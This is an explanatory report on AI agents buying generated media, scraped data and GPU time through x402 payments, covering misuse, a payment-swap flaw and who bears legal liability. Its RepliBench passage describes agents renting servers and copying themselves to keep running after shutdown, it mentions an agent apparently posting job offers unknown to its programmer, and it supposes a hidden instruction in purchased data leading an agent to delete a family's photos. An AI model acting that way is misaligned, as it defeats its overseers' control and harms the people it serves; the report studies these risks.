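Xie and colleagues need no help from the model company. They run the relay's forwarding program on attested hardware, which added about six milliseconds per request. The relay's owner can't read the messages but can still see their length, their timing and the number of tokens used. A relay owner who wants to read customers' traffic has no reason to install the system.

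The photographs of the unreleased product remain the hardest to protect, because the video seller has to see them to do the work and the firm can't check whether the seller deleted them. The firm can choose a seller it has a contract with, have the agent generate the background scenes and add the product on its own computers, or wait to buy the clips until the product is public.

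## Buying generated media, scraped data and computing power

A seller that keeps the firm's photographs harms the firm, but the firm's agent can also buy things that harm outsiders, such as a clip that shows a real person without consent or a file of strangers' posts. The seller is often the last party able to refuse such a purchase, and it may have to decide based on a single request.

### What an account tells the seller

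A customer who opens an account usually gives an email address and a payment card and accepts the seller's terms. The seller can then compare each request with earlier ones, suspend a customer who breaks the rules and give the police a name. A seller that takes a plain x402 payment gets a wallet address and the request.

Some checks work without an account. A filter that rejects prompts for nude images is equally effective whether or not the seller knows the customer. Checks that rely on the customer's identity or past requests are less effective without an account. A seller can block a wallet after misuse, but its owner can create another in moments.

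Accounts don't prevent misuse, but they help investigators identify the user afterwards. Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualized pictures of real people, including children. According to Techdirt, police have since arrested a number of users for making child sexual abuse material with it, in some cases after reports from X, the social network where Grok operates. A seller that knows only a buyer's wallet address can report the address. Investigators may then be able to trace it to an exchange that has the owner's name, but this extra step fails if the owner got the money some other way.

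A seller may also have an account with its own supplier. A reseller of video clips, for example, has an account with the company that runs the model, and that company can filter every prompt. But the company's customer is the reseller, so it can't tell whether ten bad prompts came from one buyer or ten. If it suspends the reseller, honest buyers lose the service too. The risk of suspension gives the reseller a reason to screen its buyers, but screening is harder when those buyers don't have accounts.

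| Purchase | What it adds to the agent | What the seller sees | What the seller usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated media | Pictures and video that its own model can't make or won't make | The prompt and any uploaded pictures | Whether the people shown agreed, and where the clip will appear |
| Scraped data | Pages from sites that block the agent | The web addresses or search terms | What the buyer will do with the data |
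| Computing power | Hardware, and a place to run programs away from the firm's machines | Running time, load and network traffic | What the program is for |

### Generated video and images

A video seller can use software to check the request and the finished clip for nudity, a famous name or a politician's face. Consent is harder to check because nothing in the picture proves it. A clip of a woman praising a firm's new product looks the same whether she is a paid actor, an invented person or a stranger whose photograph the agent found online.

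Some companies avoid the problem by refusing to generate real people. When OpenAI opened its Sora 2 video model to developers in October 2025, it barred them from generating real people and rejected uploaded pictures that contained human faces. Such a rule also stops a customer from using a photograph of its own founder, even with the founder's consent. A seller with accounts could make an exception for a customer that has proved its identity and supplied a signed release. Without accounts, a seller must either refuse all such requests or trust every customer who makes one.

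An invented "bank employee" in front of a real bank's logo can mislead people as well as an impersonated celebrity can, but a filter that looks for celebrities would let it through. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a rule against impersonating governments and businesses. In September 2026 it asked for comments on whether to update the rule or take other action against advertising practices that may spread such scams, according to Newsroom America. The effort concerns the platforms that show the advertisements, which can at least see where a clip ends up.

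Provenance marks help viewers recognize synthetic media after the sale. One kind is a signed record, attached to the file, of how the media was made. Another is a watermark in the picture itself, such as SynthID, which Google puts in the output of its Veo models. The attached record is easy to lose and may disappear if the agent joins six clips on a rented GPU and saves them as a new file. A watermark survives more editing, but a viewer needs the right detector to find it. Neither mark shows whether the person in the clip gave consent.

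### The laws on synthetic media

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Its rules for platforms took effect in May 2026. A platform that hosts users' content must remove such images and any copies within 48 hours of a request, according to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), which reprints the Federal Trade Commission's advice to victims. The commission sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026.

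These duties begin when somebody publishes an image. A pay-per-call seller that returns a file to one buyer doesn't obviously host anything for the public, so the 48-hour rule may never apply to it. The person in the image also has nothing to report until someone publishes it.

Minnesota has tried to regulate the tools instead, with a law against "nudification" software, which undresses people in photographs. xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Techdirt's Mike Masnick, who has no sympathy for such apps, considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A law of this kind would apply to a seller at the moment of sale, where the Take It Down Act is weakest. But legislators have to define the forbidden tool without covering general image editors, which can also undress people in photographs on request.

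Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative systems to mark their output as artificial in a form that software can detect. It also requires anyone who uses such a system professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for both duties, and the European Commission later proposed extra time for generators already on sale. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes realistic pictures of existing objects and places, so a firm might have to label a convincing clip of its own product. If a reseller strips out the marks, the firm could unknowingly publish unmarked video.

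### Scraped data and blocked sites

An agent can open most web pages itself, but it often pays a scraper because a site blocks automated visitors. The seller's main product may therefore be a way around the block. The seller spreads its requests over many internet addresses and makes them look like visits from ordinary browsers. Several American rulings in 2026 dealt with parts of this business and reached differing conclusions.

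The first involved an agent that shops for its user. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can look for products on Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out and objected that the assistant didn't identify itself as an agent. A lower court ordered Perplexity to stop, relying on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, canceled that order.

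Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned as follows:

1. The law punishes a person or company that "accesses" a computer without authorization, and access means entering the computer system.
2. The assistant runs in a browser on the user's own machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly.
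3. The assistant is a tool and can't itself be the person who enters.
4. So the user enters Amazon's computers with the tool's help, and Amazon is unlikely to prove that Perplexity does.

The court added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity. It limited the decision to the facts of the case, left other kinds of claims open, and noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

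A pay-per-call scraper, by contrast, uses its own servers to request the page and sends the buyer a copy, so the second step of the argument fails and the scraper appears to be the party that accesses the site. Even so, it may not be violating the CFAA. In an earlier case between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, the same court doubted in 2022 that the CFAA forbids collecting pages anyone can view without a password. Scraping the firm's 200 public product pages therefore carries little risk under the CFAA, while scraping pages behind a login carries much more. But hiQ later lost on LinkedIn's separate claim that it had broken the site's user agreement.

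Google sued SerpApi, which sells copies of Google's search results, in December 2025, accusing it of getting past SearchGuard, a system that blocks automated visitors. Google relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a copyright law that forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. Google made one claim for bypassing the lock and another for selling a service that does so, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*.

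In July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed both. Search Engine Journal's *Court Dismisses Google’s DMCA Claims Against SerpApi* reports that blocking scrapers from results with no copyrighted content doesn't count as protecting copyright. Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO’s and Webmasters, Googles’ SERPAPI “Scraping” Lawsuit Tossed* adds that this part of the dismissal was permanent. Google could try again over copyrighted items such as licensed images if it could allege that their owners had authorized SearchGuard to protect them. The judge dismissed Google's new version in November too, but gave the company until November 30 to correct it. Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that she didn't rule that SerpApi's scraping is lawful.

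Reddit has done better than Google in its case against SerpApi over SearchGuard. Reddit's posts appear in Google's results under a license, and it accuses SerpApi of getting past SearchGuard to copy them. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a ruling that lets most of the DMCA claims proceed. The defendants argued that a technical barrier can't control access to something any person can read. The court compared SearchGuard to a door that recognizes residents' faces and stays shut for everyone else. It distinguished Google's case because Reddit had described specific license terms that require protection against unauthorized access.

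Reddit also sued Perplexity, which bought SerpApi's service to find material for its answers. The court allowed the claim that Perplexity itself bypassed the lock, because it allegedly set the parameters and ran the queries. A buyer agent that sends its own search terms to a scraper does something similar. Reddit has not yet proved its allegations, and the court decided only that they are sufficient for the claim to go forward. Still, the ruling suggests that a firm that pays a scraper for each page may carry legal risk itself.

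Copyright doesn't protect facts such as prices and star ratings, but a long review or a product photograph is usually copyrighted. The firm can reduce its copyright risk by asking only for prices and ratings, although the scraper may have to load the whole page to find them.

### Personal data in bulk

A scraping service that receives an order for 2,500 posts from X can't easily tell whether the buyer is counting complaints about a product or building files on the people who complained. The service could refuse searches for a person's name, but that would also block a search for the founder of a rival company.

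The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data even if the person posted it publicly. Whoever decides why and how to collect the data has the main duties, including having a lawful reason and, with some exceptions, telling the people concerned. A firm can't avoid these duties by having an agent make the decision and a seller collect the data. Many US state privacy laws are looser because they exempt publicly available information.

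A scraped copy also remains with the buyer after the user deletes the original post. According to Loeb & Loeb, the court in Reddit's case gave weight to users' ability to delete what they have written, which lets them talk candidly about subjects such as addiction and fertility. A scraper could tell customers with accounts that a record has been withdrawn, but it has no obvious way to contact a customer it knows only by a wallet address.

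### Computing power

The seller of a GPU hour can measure how hard the processor works and how much traffic leaves the machine. Training a small model, rendering a video and guessing passwords can all keep a GPU busy for that hour. The seller could also inspect the programs, but business customers pay for privacy and wouldn't accept routine inspection.

Cloud companies depend heavily on checking their customers. They ask for a payment card, give new accounts low limits on powerful processors and raise those limits as the customer builds a history. A stricter rule, proposed by the US Commerce Department in January 2024, would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number and internet addresses. An x402 payment supplies one of these, the means of payment.

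Accepting payment without an account therefore weakens safeguards more for compute than for media. A video seller can still read the prompt, but a GPU seller that doesn't check its customers has little other information about what they intend to do. It can cap the hours that one wallet may rent, block traffic typical of attacks, and limit buyers to a fixed menu of programs, such as rendering or running a named model. The fixed menu is the strongest of these safeguards because the seller knows what the machine will be used for, but the agent loses the freedom to run other programs, which made the machine useful.

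Since November 19, 2026, a newer American rule has required companies to have a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them. One hour on one processor is far from significant, but a data center can only add up what a Chinese company has rented if it knows which customers are Chinese companies, and it can't tell that from their wallet addresses.

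So far, agents spend very little. TRM estimated that they spend a total of $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402, enough to keep three to six H100s running at fal's lowest rate. Renting a thousand H100s for 30 days at that rate would cost about $1.8 million. Anyone who wants to train a large model is more likely to sign a contract under a false company name than to rent the chips through many agents with wallets.

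### Agents that rent their own machines

Researchers have also tested whether an agent could acquire computers for its own use, for example to keep running after its owner tries to shut it down. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, split this ability into 20 families of tasks, such as obtaining money, renting servers and copying a model's weights. The models of the time could start machines at cloud companies, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies of themselves that would keep running.

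RepliBench appeared in April 2025, a month before x402, and the models it tested are now several generations old. By December 2025 the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put success on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023. These controlled tests measured separate skills, so they don't show that a model could complete the whole sequence against real defenses, or that it would try. But the identity check was one of the few steps that held the earlier models back, and a GPU seller that accepts any funded wallet doesn't have one. The agent still needs money, so a spending limit it can't change is a real obstacle.

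### What agents commission from people

The best direct evidence of what AI agents order in an open marketplace comes from RentAHuman.ai, a site that opened in February 2026 so that agents could hire people for tasks such as taking photographs or making deliveries. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected all 303 job offers publicly visible there on February 20. One offer can seek many workers, and the 303 offers had 12,049 openings in total.

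The researchers sorted the offers by how the poster had connected to the site. They counted 204 posted through the website, 52 through an API key and 47 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. API keys and MCP together account for 32.7% of the offers. That figure doesn't measure how many offers agents posted on their own initiative, because a person can write a script that uses an API key or tell an agent exactly what to post, and an agent can also operate a website. The timing does suggest automation. The median gap between offers was 4 minutes for those posted through an API key or MCP, compared with 34 minutes for those posted through the website. One MCP account posted 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds.

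Two coders labeled every offer independently and agreed closely on which ones raised security concerns. They placed those in six classes:

| Class | Offers | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Creating email accounts in bulk |
| Standing in for someone | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under another person's profile |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Taking photographs that record their location |
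| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following a page, with 500 places |
| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assistance with one-time passwords |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Registering at a crypto exchange through the poster's link |

The classes total 35 offers, or 12% of the sample, but elsewhere the paper reports 51 abuse cases, or 17%. Its headline price of $25 per worker is the median for nearly all the offers, including the harmless ones.

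The label "abuse" also covers some mild requests. Seven of the twelve reconnaissance offers came from an automated system that paid people to phone a public library and report its opening hours. Another offer asked someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona with a cold drink. The researchers count these as reconnaissance because the same method could check whether a particular person is at work. That is a fair warning about what the site makes possible, but not evidence that anyone had bad intentions. The plainest frauds the paper quotes, the email accounts and the job interviews, came through the website, so people may well have written them.

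Few of the places offered had led to a purchase. By one count in the paper, workers had filled 295 of the 12,049 places, or 2.4%, and by another only 0.8%. The site was two weeks old and had attracted a lot of press, so some posters were probably trying it out. One agent account advertised for a designer to build it a robot body. Another, called "Cursor Agent", posted seven offers for software and design work, apparently from inside a programmer's code editor. The data don't show whether the programmer knew. If they didn't, the agent was using a market in a way its principal hadn't foreseen.

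Simple screening would have caught many problem offers. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules, such as flagging offers that mention account creation or that move the conversation to another messaging service. The rules flagged 52 of 303 offers, and the researchers counted one of those as a false alarm. They had already labeled the same 303 offers when they wrote the rules, so the result shows how well the rules fit this sample. The paper acknowledges that posters who knew the rules could reword their offers.

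### Why a seller can miss the purpose

The workers who phoned the library could see a script and a fee, but not who wanted the opening hours or why. The site told them little about their employer. Its records listed the poster as "human" for 300 of the 303 offers, including every one that arrived through an API key or MCP. When an agent divides a task among several providers, a scraper or video seller knows similarly little about the buyer and the purpose.

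Part of the problem is that honest buyers far outnumber dishonest ones who place the same orders. Suppose that one buyer in 100,000 plans to impersonate a company director and needs three purchases: pages about the director, a talking clip and an hour of editing on a GPU. Suppose also that 1% of honest buyers make each of these purchases. For each purchase, about a thousand honest buyers would then place the same kind of order as the impostor, so refusing such orders would turn away about a thousand honest customers to stop one impostor.

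Honest buyers also buy these items together, as the firm in the product video example does with pages, clips and GPU time. If they chose each item independently, only one in a million would buy all three, and a buyer of all three would have about a 91% chance of being the impostor. If a tenth of the honest buyers of any one item buy all three, that chance falls to about 1%. Someone who sees all three orders is therefore better able to find the impostor only if they can also see details in the orders, such as the same director's name in each.

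Few parties can see the whole task. A facilitator knows which wallet paid which seller but doesn't receive the generated clip or the scraped pages. A large platform like Apify can see everything a customer buys there, but not what they buy elsewhere. The company that runs the agent's model is best placed to see the whole task, because the model reads it before buying anything. The model can refuse at that point, unless the principal has chosen a downloadable model with its refusals trained away.

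Better oversight of this kind conflicts with the firm's privacy, because an honest firm that uses code names and new wallets to protect its plans looks very much like a buyer hiding wrongdoing.

### Refusals, and misuse without agents

None of these harms began with agents. People made the Grok images themselves, and lawsuits over scraping began long before x402 existed. Earlier studies that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary site for hiring people, involved abuse such as creating fake accounts. That is well above either figure for RentAHuman.ai. The samples and definitions differ, so the comparison doesn't show that agents behave better than people, but it also doesn't support the idea that a market for agents is unusually corrupt.

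Many providers also refuse harmful requests already, and they can keep doing so whether a person or an agent is paying. For an openly illegal request, such as a prompt for a sexual image of a named person, an agent that can pay has little advantage over a person using a website, because the same filter applies to both and either can look for a seller that doesn't have one.

An agent can do tedious work quickly. In a few minutes, it can divide a job into harmless-looking parts, send each to a different seller, and try another seller whenever a request fails. A person could do the same with accounts, but would have to open each one and might lose it after the first complaint. Paying by the call removes that delay for both honest and dishonest buyers.

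Sellers can set different rules for different products. A video company could sell clips made from text prompts to anyone with a wallet, but require a verified account before it accepts a photograph of a face. A scraping company could sell product pages without such an account and require one for people's profiles. A GPU seller could let anyone run fixed programs, but require an account to rent an unrestricted machine. The firm's agent could then buy its 200 product pages, and clips of the product made from a written description, without an account. It would need an account for the GPU hour if it wanted to run its own editing software.

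## Who answers for what a purchased service does

An account gives a buyer and a seller each other's names, which matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the product video agent, buying without an account, spends $1 of the firm's leftover $7 on 200 customer reviews of a rival product. The provider advertises "verified buyer reviews" but forwards the order to a supplier it never names. The supplier logs in to a members-only site with somebody else's password and copies the reviews. The agent puts two of them into the video, with the writers' names. A month later, the site's owner recognizes the reviews and writes to the firm.

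### Cause, control, identity and liability

Several parties caused this harm, in the sense that it wouldn't have happened without them. The firm's agent placed the first order, the provider placed an order with the supplier, and the supplier used the password. The firm is also the main cause of a separate harm, because it published the reviewers' names.

Preventing a harm takes both control and knowledge. The provider could have asked where the reviews came from. The firm could have told its agent to leave out names, but it had no way to check where the provider got the reviews. A party is identifiable if the injured people can connect it to a legal name and an address for court papers. Liability is a duty under a particular law to pay or make amends. Someone who caused a harm may not be liable if they took reasonable care, while an employer may be liable for something an employee did.

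| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | That its agent was buying research material | The budget, the permitted sellers and the final video | Its instructions and the agent's steps, if it kept logs |
| Provider | Who the supplier was, and perhaps how it worked | The listing and the choice of supplier | The order it received and the order it placed |
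| Supplier | That it used another person's login | How it collected the reviews | How it got the data, though it has every reason to stay silent |
| Marketplace | The listing and the payment address | Who may list, and on what terms | The wording of the listing, if it saved old versions |
| Facilitator | Two wallet addresses and an amount | Whether to settle the payment | That $1 moved |

The firm is the easiest party to find because its name is on the video, but it had the least to do with the stolen login. The x402 payment links the firm's wallet to the provider's, but the trail may end there because the provider could have paid its supplier by bank transfer. The site's owner may learn more from its login records, which could show whose account opened the 200 reviews.

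### What the payment proves

The firm's natural defense is that it ordered ordinary public reviews. Its payment can't confirm this, because an "exact" x402 signature doesn't cover the item bought. The request names the item, but that part is unsigned.

Ling and colleagues showed that a buyer can request one item, sign the payment for it, and then attach the signature to a request for another item at the same price. This worked in all 100 trials in a shop that the researchers ran themselves. None of Coinbase's four official software kits for sellers had a sound check against it. The TypeScript and Python kits compared only the blockchain and the pricing scheme. The Java kit compared the requested address with a copy inside the payment message, but the buyer could edit that copy without invalidating the signature. The Go kit left the whole check to the facilitator, which has no information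 about what the buyer requested. Li and colleagues separately found software that failed to tie payments to items, and they also reported the problem to Coinbase.

The seller still receives the right sum, so the direct loss is small. The swap matters more when the second item has its own restrictions, such as an identity check or a limit on stock. In June 2026, 331 of the 868 web hosts in Coinbase's catalogue (38%) offered groups of items at the same price. A typical group had three items and the largest had 178. Ling and colleagues didn't test whether those sellers would accept a swapped payment, and any past swaps would have left no trace on the blockchain.

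The gap also limits what an auditor can learn when nobody has cheated. If a provider sells *k* items at $1 each, a $1 payment doesn't show which one was bought. After *n* such payments, there are *k*ⁿ possible purchase histories, or 59,049 for three items and ten payments.

Suppose the provider in this case sells both "public reviews" and "member reviews" for $1 each. Neither side can use the payment to show which the firm ordered, so each has to rely on its own logs, which it could have altered. A unique price for each item would help, but buyers often put their search terms in the body of the request, so two payments for the same item can still be for very different data.

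Ling and colleagues propose adding a digest of the whole request to the signature. A digest is a short code computed from a message, and changing even one character of the message produces a different code. The signed message would grow from

(payee, amount, one-time number, expiry)

to

(payee, amount, one-time number, expiry, H(method, web address, body)),

where H is the function that computes the digest and "method" is the type of web request. The seller would compute the digest of the request it received and refuse the payment if the two didn't match. Later, either side could produce the original request, and an auditor could check it against the signature. Somebody has to keep that request, because nobody can reconstruct it from the digest.

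The researchers left this fix out of their defense tests because it requires a change to the protocol. The token contract takes a fixed set of fields, so a seller can't add another. A possible workaround is to compute the one-time number from the digest and a secret random value, since the contract accepts any number the wallet hasn't used. The random value would also stop outsiders from guessing a request and checking their guess against the public blockchain.

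A signed request would show that the firm asked for reviews of a named product, but not which reviews came back or how the provider got them. To cover those, the provider would have to sign its response together with a statement of where it got the reviews. The statement could be false, but the firm would have evidence of who made it.

### Whether the purchase binds the firm

In the United States, a purchase by a firm's AI agent very probably binds the firm. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Under UETA, two parties' "electronic agents" can make a contract even if no person knew about it or read its terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, which applies if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. UETA's drafters were mostly thinking of programs that follow preset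 instructions, which they treated as tools whose users answer for the results. They also foresaw autonomous programs and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" to them. UETA allows individuals to undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a machine, but this doesn't help a firm whose own software made a bad purchase.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has written a newer template, the Model Law on Automated Contracting. The UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on the text without a vote on December 4, 2024, according to the record of its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a separate template meant to help Commonwealth countries enact it.

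Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL's guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The firm did all three, so the purchase of the reviews is attributed to the firm rather than the model company. The guide treats liability separately, so other laws decide whether the firm must compensate the site.

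Article 8, which countries may leave out, prevents a seller from relying on an agent's action if the buyer couldn't reasonably have expected it and the seller knew or should have known that. It wouldn't undo the review order, because a firm that sends an agent to research rival products can expect it to buy reviews. The firm would have a better case if the agent had bought the same 200 reviews seven times within a minute, since the provider should have suspected a fault.

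Article 10 could matter more to the provider. Under it, a party can't escape the consequences of breaking a rule solely because it used an automated system. If the provider's own purchasing agent picked the supplier, that alone wouldn't excuse the provider.

### Whether anyone can blame the software

Air Canada used a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The chatbot on its website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. Another page on the site stated the opposite, and the airline refused to pay. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

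The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would make the provider responsible for the words "verified buyer reviews" in its listing, even if an AI agent wrote them. The firm would still have to show that the words were misleading and that it reasonably relied on them. Only the firm's agent read the listing, and the case doesn't settle whether an agent's reliance counts as its principal's, because Moffatt read the chatbot's answer himself.

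California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, known by its bill number, AB 316, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Under this law, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban narrow but targeted.

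Suppose one of the reviewers lives in California and sues the firm. The firm can't defend itself by claiming that the agent chose the reviews on its own, but it can argue that it had no reason to expect a stolen login two steps down the chain. That argument is much weaker for the names in the video, which the firm could have removed before publishing.

An agent's autonomy could therefore still matter when a court decides what was foreseeable. The legislature's own analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), warns that courts may struggle with foreseeability when a system behaves in ways its developers and users couldn't foresee. AB 316 itself doesn't specify how detailed the foresight must be. A court may excuse the firm if it asks whether the firm could have foreseen this particular supplier, but may not if it asks only whether the firm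 could have foreseen that an agent buying from strangers might get improperly obtained data.

The reviewer also has to prove that the firm broke some legal duty, because AB 316 removes a defense but doesn't create a new basis for liability. California generally lets an injured person collect all of their economic losses from any one of several parties who negligently caused them, so a reviewer who succeeds could collect the full amount from the firm, which is easy to find. If a court put those losses at $10,000 and the firm's share of the fault at 10%, the firm might have to pay the full $10,000 and then try to recover $9,000 from a provider and supplier it may never find.

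### What the EU directive covers

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for certain harms from defective products even if they weren't at fault. Software now counts as a product, including software that runs on the seller's servers, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

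The directive is nonetheless a poor fit for the reviews:

- Reviews are information, which doesn't count as a product.
- The reviewers' complaint is about privacy, and a privacy violation alone doesn't trigger liability.
- The site's owner and the firm are businesses, while the directive compensates only natural persons.
- The $1 and the cost of remaking the video are purely financial losses, which it also excludes.

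The directive would fit better if a consumer's agent bought the reviews and a hidden instruction in them led the agent to delete the family's photographs. The directive covers the destruction of personal files, and a weakness in cybersecurity can make a product defective, so the family could have a claim against the agent's developer. A developer can't escape responsibility by designing a product that can develop unexpected behavior. The firm couldn't make the same claim for its product photographs, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes.

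The developer might not answer for the review service itself. An outside digital service counts as part of a product only if the manufacturer supplies it or consents to the connection. A manufacturer doesn't consent just by making a connection technically possible or recommending certain brands. A developer that lets its agent pay any x402 seller probably hasn't consented to each one, but it may have consented to a particular scraper if it presents that scraper as part of its agent.

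For most purchases that go wrong, victims in Europe still depend on contracts, data protection rules and national laws that require proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the resulting gaps, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along a chain of AI companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are divided over reviving the proposal. The withdrawn text might not have exposed the unnamed supplier, because its duty to disclose evidence covered only high-risk AI systems, and a review scraper probably isn't one.

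### What the contracts leave open

The firm has a contract with its wallet company, and the provider has contracts with its facilitator and its supplier. The firm and the provider may have no agreement beyond the sale, because a plain x402 reply includes the payment terms but not who is responsible for bad data. The x402 FAQ, which Ling and colleagues cite, describes an "exact" payment as irreversible and leaves refunds to the seller.

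Online service companies commonly make the account holder responsible for activity on the account, offer the service "as is" and cap their liability. Under such terms, the wallet company and the marketplace would owe little for the reviews. Some banks are at least as strict about agents. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned on October 13 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses. Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026) reports that the bank also blocks outside agents from customer accounts.

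The provider could link to its own terms, including one that requires the buyer to cover any legal claims over the data. Under UETA, those terms could bind the firm even if nobody there read them. Courts usually require reasonable notice of such terms, but it isn't clear what counts as notice to an agent. This is a large risk to accept unseen for a $1 purchase, so wallet software should reject any sale with terms the firm hasn't approved.

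Marketplaces could settle much of this with rules that both buyers and sellers accept on joining. UNCITRAL's guide encourages such agreements, including on who bears the risk of unexpected results. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms for automated contracts between businesses, but the European Law Institute hadn't approved the draft of May 28, 2026. Any such terms would bind only those who accept them, and the reviewers and the members-only site aren't party to any of these contracts.

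### Where to place the responsibility

The simplest proposal is to make the principal answer for whatever its agent buys, since the principal chooses the agent, sets its limits and benefits from the purchase. UNCITRAL's guide starts from a similar principle for contracts, that a business using an automated system bears the risk of its output. But a principal can't inspect a supplier it doesn't know exists, so stricter liability wouldn't make it better at detecting a stolen login. It could only buy less from unfamiliar suppliers, which would also hurt honest new ones.

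The provider is better placed to prevent the harm because it chooses the supplier and can demand proof of the source. But many providers have little money and can disappear. The owner of an anonymous wallet has little reason to obey a court order to pay $10,000 when they can open another shop the same day, so liability would mostly discipline sellers that have a reputation or assets to protect.

A marketplace can require every seller to give its name and disclose its suppliers. The EU has moved some way toward this for physical goods and software. According to the European Parliament's summary of the new directive, online platforms can be liable for defective products sold through them. However, agents can buy without a marketplace's catalogue once they have a seller's address. Ling and colleagues found that only 6.9% of the sellers actively collecting x402 payments on Base were in Coinbase's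 catalogue. Heavy obligations on marketplaces could push even more trade outside them.

Facilitators are harder to avoid. In the same study, 195 of 263 active sellers on Base (74%) relied on what appears to be a single settlement operator. A facilitator could refuse payments to an address after a proven complaint, but it couldn't have spotted the reviews in advance, because it sees a $1 payment and not the data. Making it liable for the data would force it to read every purchase, including honest firms' lawful confidential information. Even then, a seller could settle payments without a facilitator.

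The most promising arrangement may be to require each seller in the chain to either name its supplier or accept liability in the supplier's place. The Product Liability Directive has a similar rule for distributors, who can become liable if they fail to name the manufacturer or their own supplier within a month of a request. Extending the rule to data would take new legislation, but it would give providers a reason to identify their suppliers before a sale and keep the records. It would also place the duty on the only party certain to know the supplier's name. Its main weakness is that a provider could name a worthless shell company, so a court would also need to ask whether the provider had checked that the supplier was real.

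### Identifiers, insurance and deposits

An agent identifier is a credential that lets sellers see which agent is calling and, in stronger versions, who vouches for it. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from 2025, has agents sign their requests so that shops can recognize them. An ERC-8004 number is weaker, since anyone can register one without proving who they are. Identifiers help a seller trace a buyer that misuses a service, but they also make it easier to track an honest firm's purchases. A trusted company could hold the principal's real name and release it only on a court order, although that company would then be an attractive target for thieves. In the reviews case, the supplier is the unidentified party, so an identifier for the buyer wouldn't help unless sellers and their suppliers had identifiers too.

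Insurance could pay injured people even when nobody can find the party at fault, but it is hard to price. Suppose a claim over stolen data costs $50,000. If one order in a million leads to such a claim, the insurer must collect 5 cents per order to break even, or 5% of a $1 purchase. If the rate is one in 10,000, it must collect $5, five times the purchase price. The insurer can't work out the true rate from public payment counts, because self-payments inflate them. Insurance also gives buyers less reason to be careful, unless the policy requires precautions such as a list of approved sellers.

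A deposit gives a party something to lose even if nobody knows its name. Ling and colleagues sketch a deposit scheme to protect sellers from buyers who start expensive jobs and then fail to pay. The buyer locks up a bond, and the seller can claim it by presenting the signed request and the blockchain's record of the failed payment, both of which a program can check. No comparable record shows that a supplier used a stolen password, so a person would have to judge that dispute.

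The size of the deposit is a problem too, since most sellers earn so little. If a dishonest seller expects to gain *G* and has a probability *p* of losing its deposit *D*, the deposit makes fraud unprofitable only when

*pD* > *G*.

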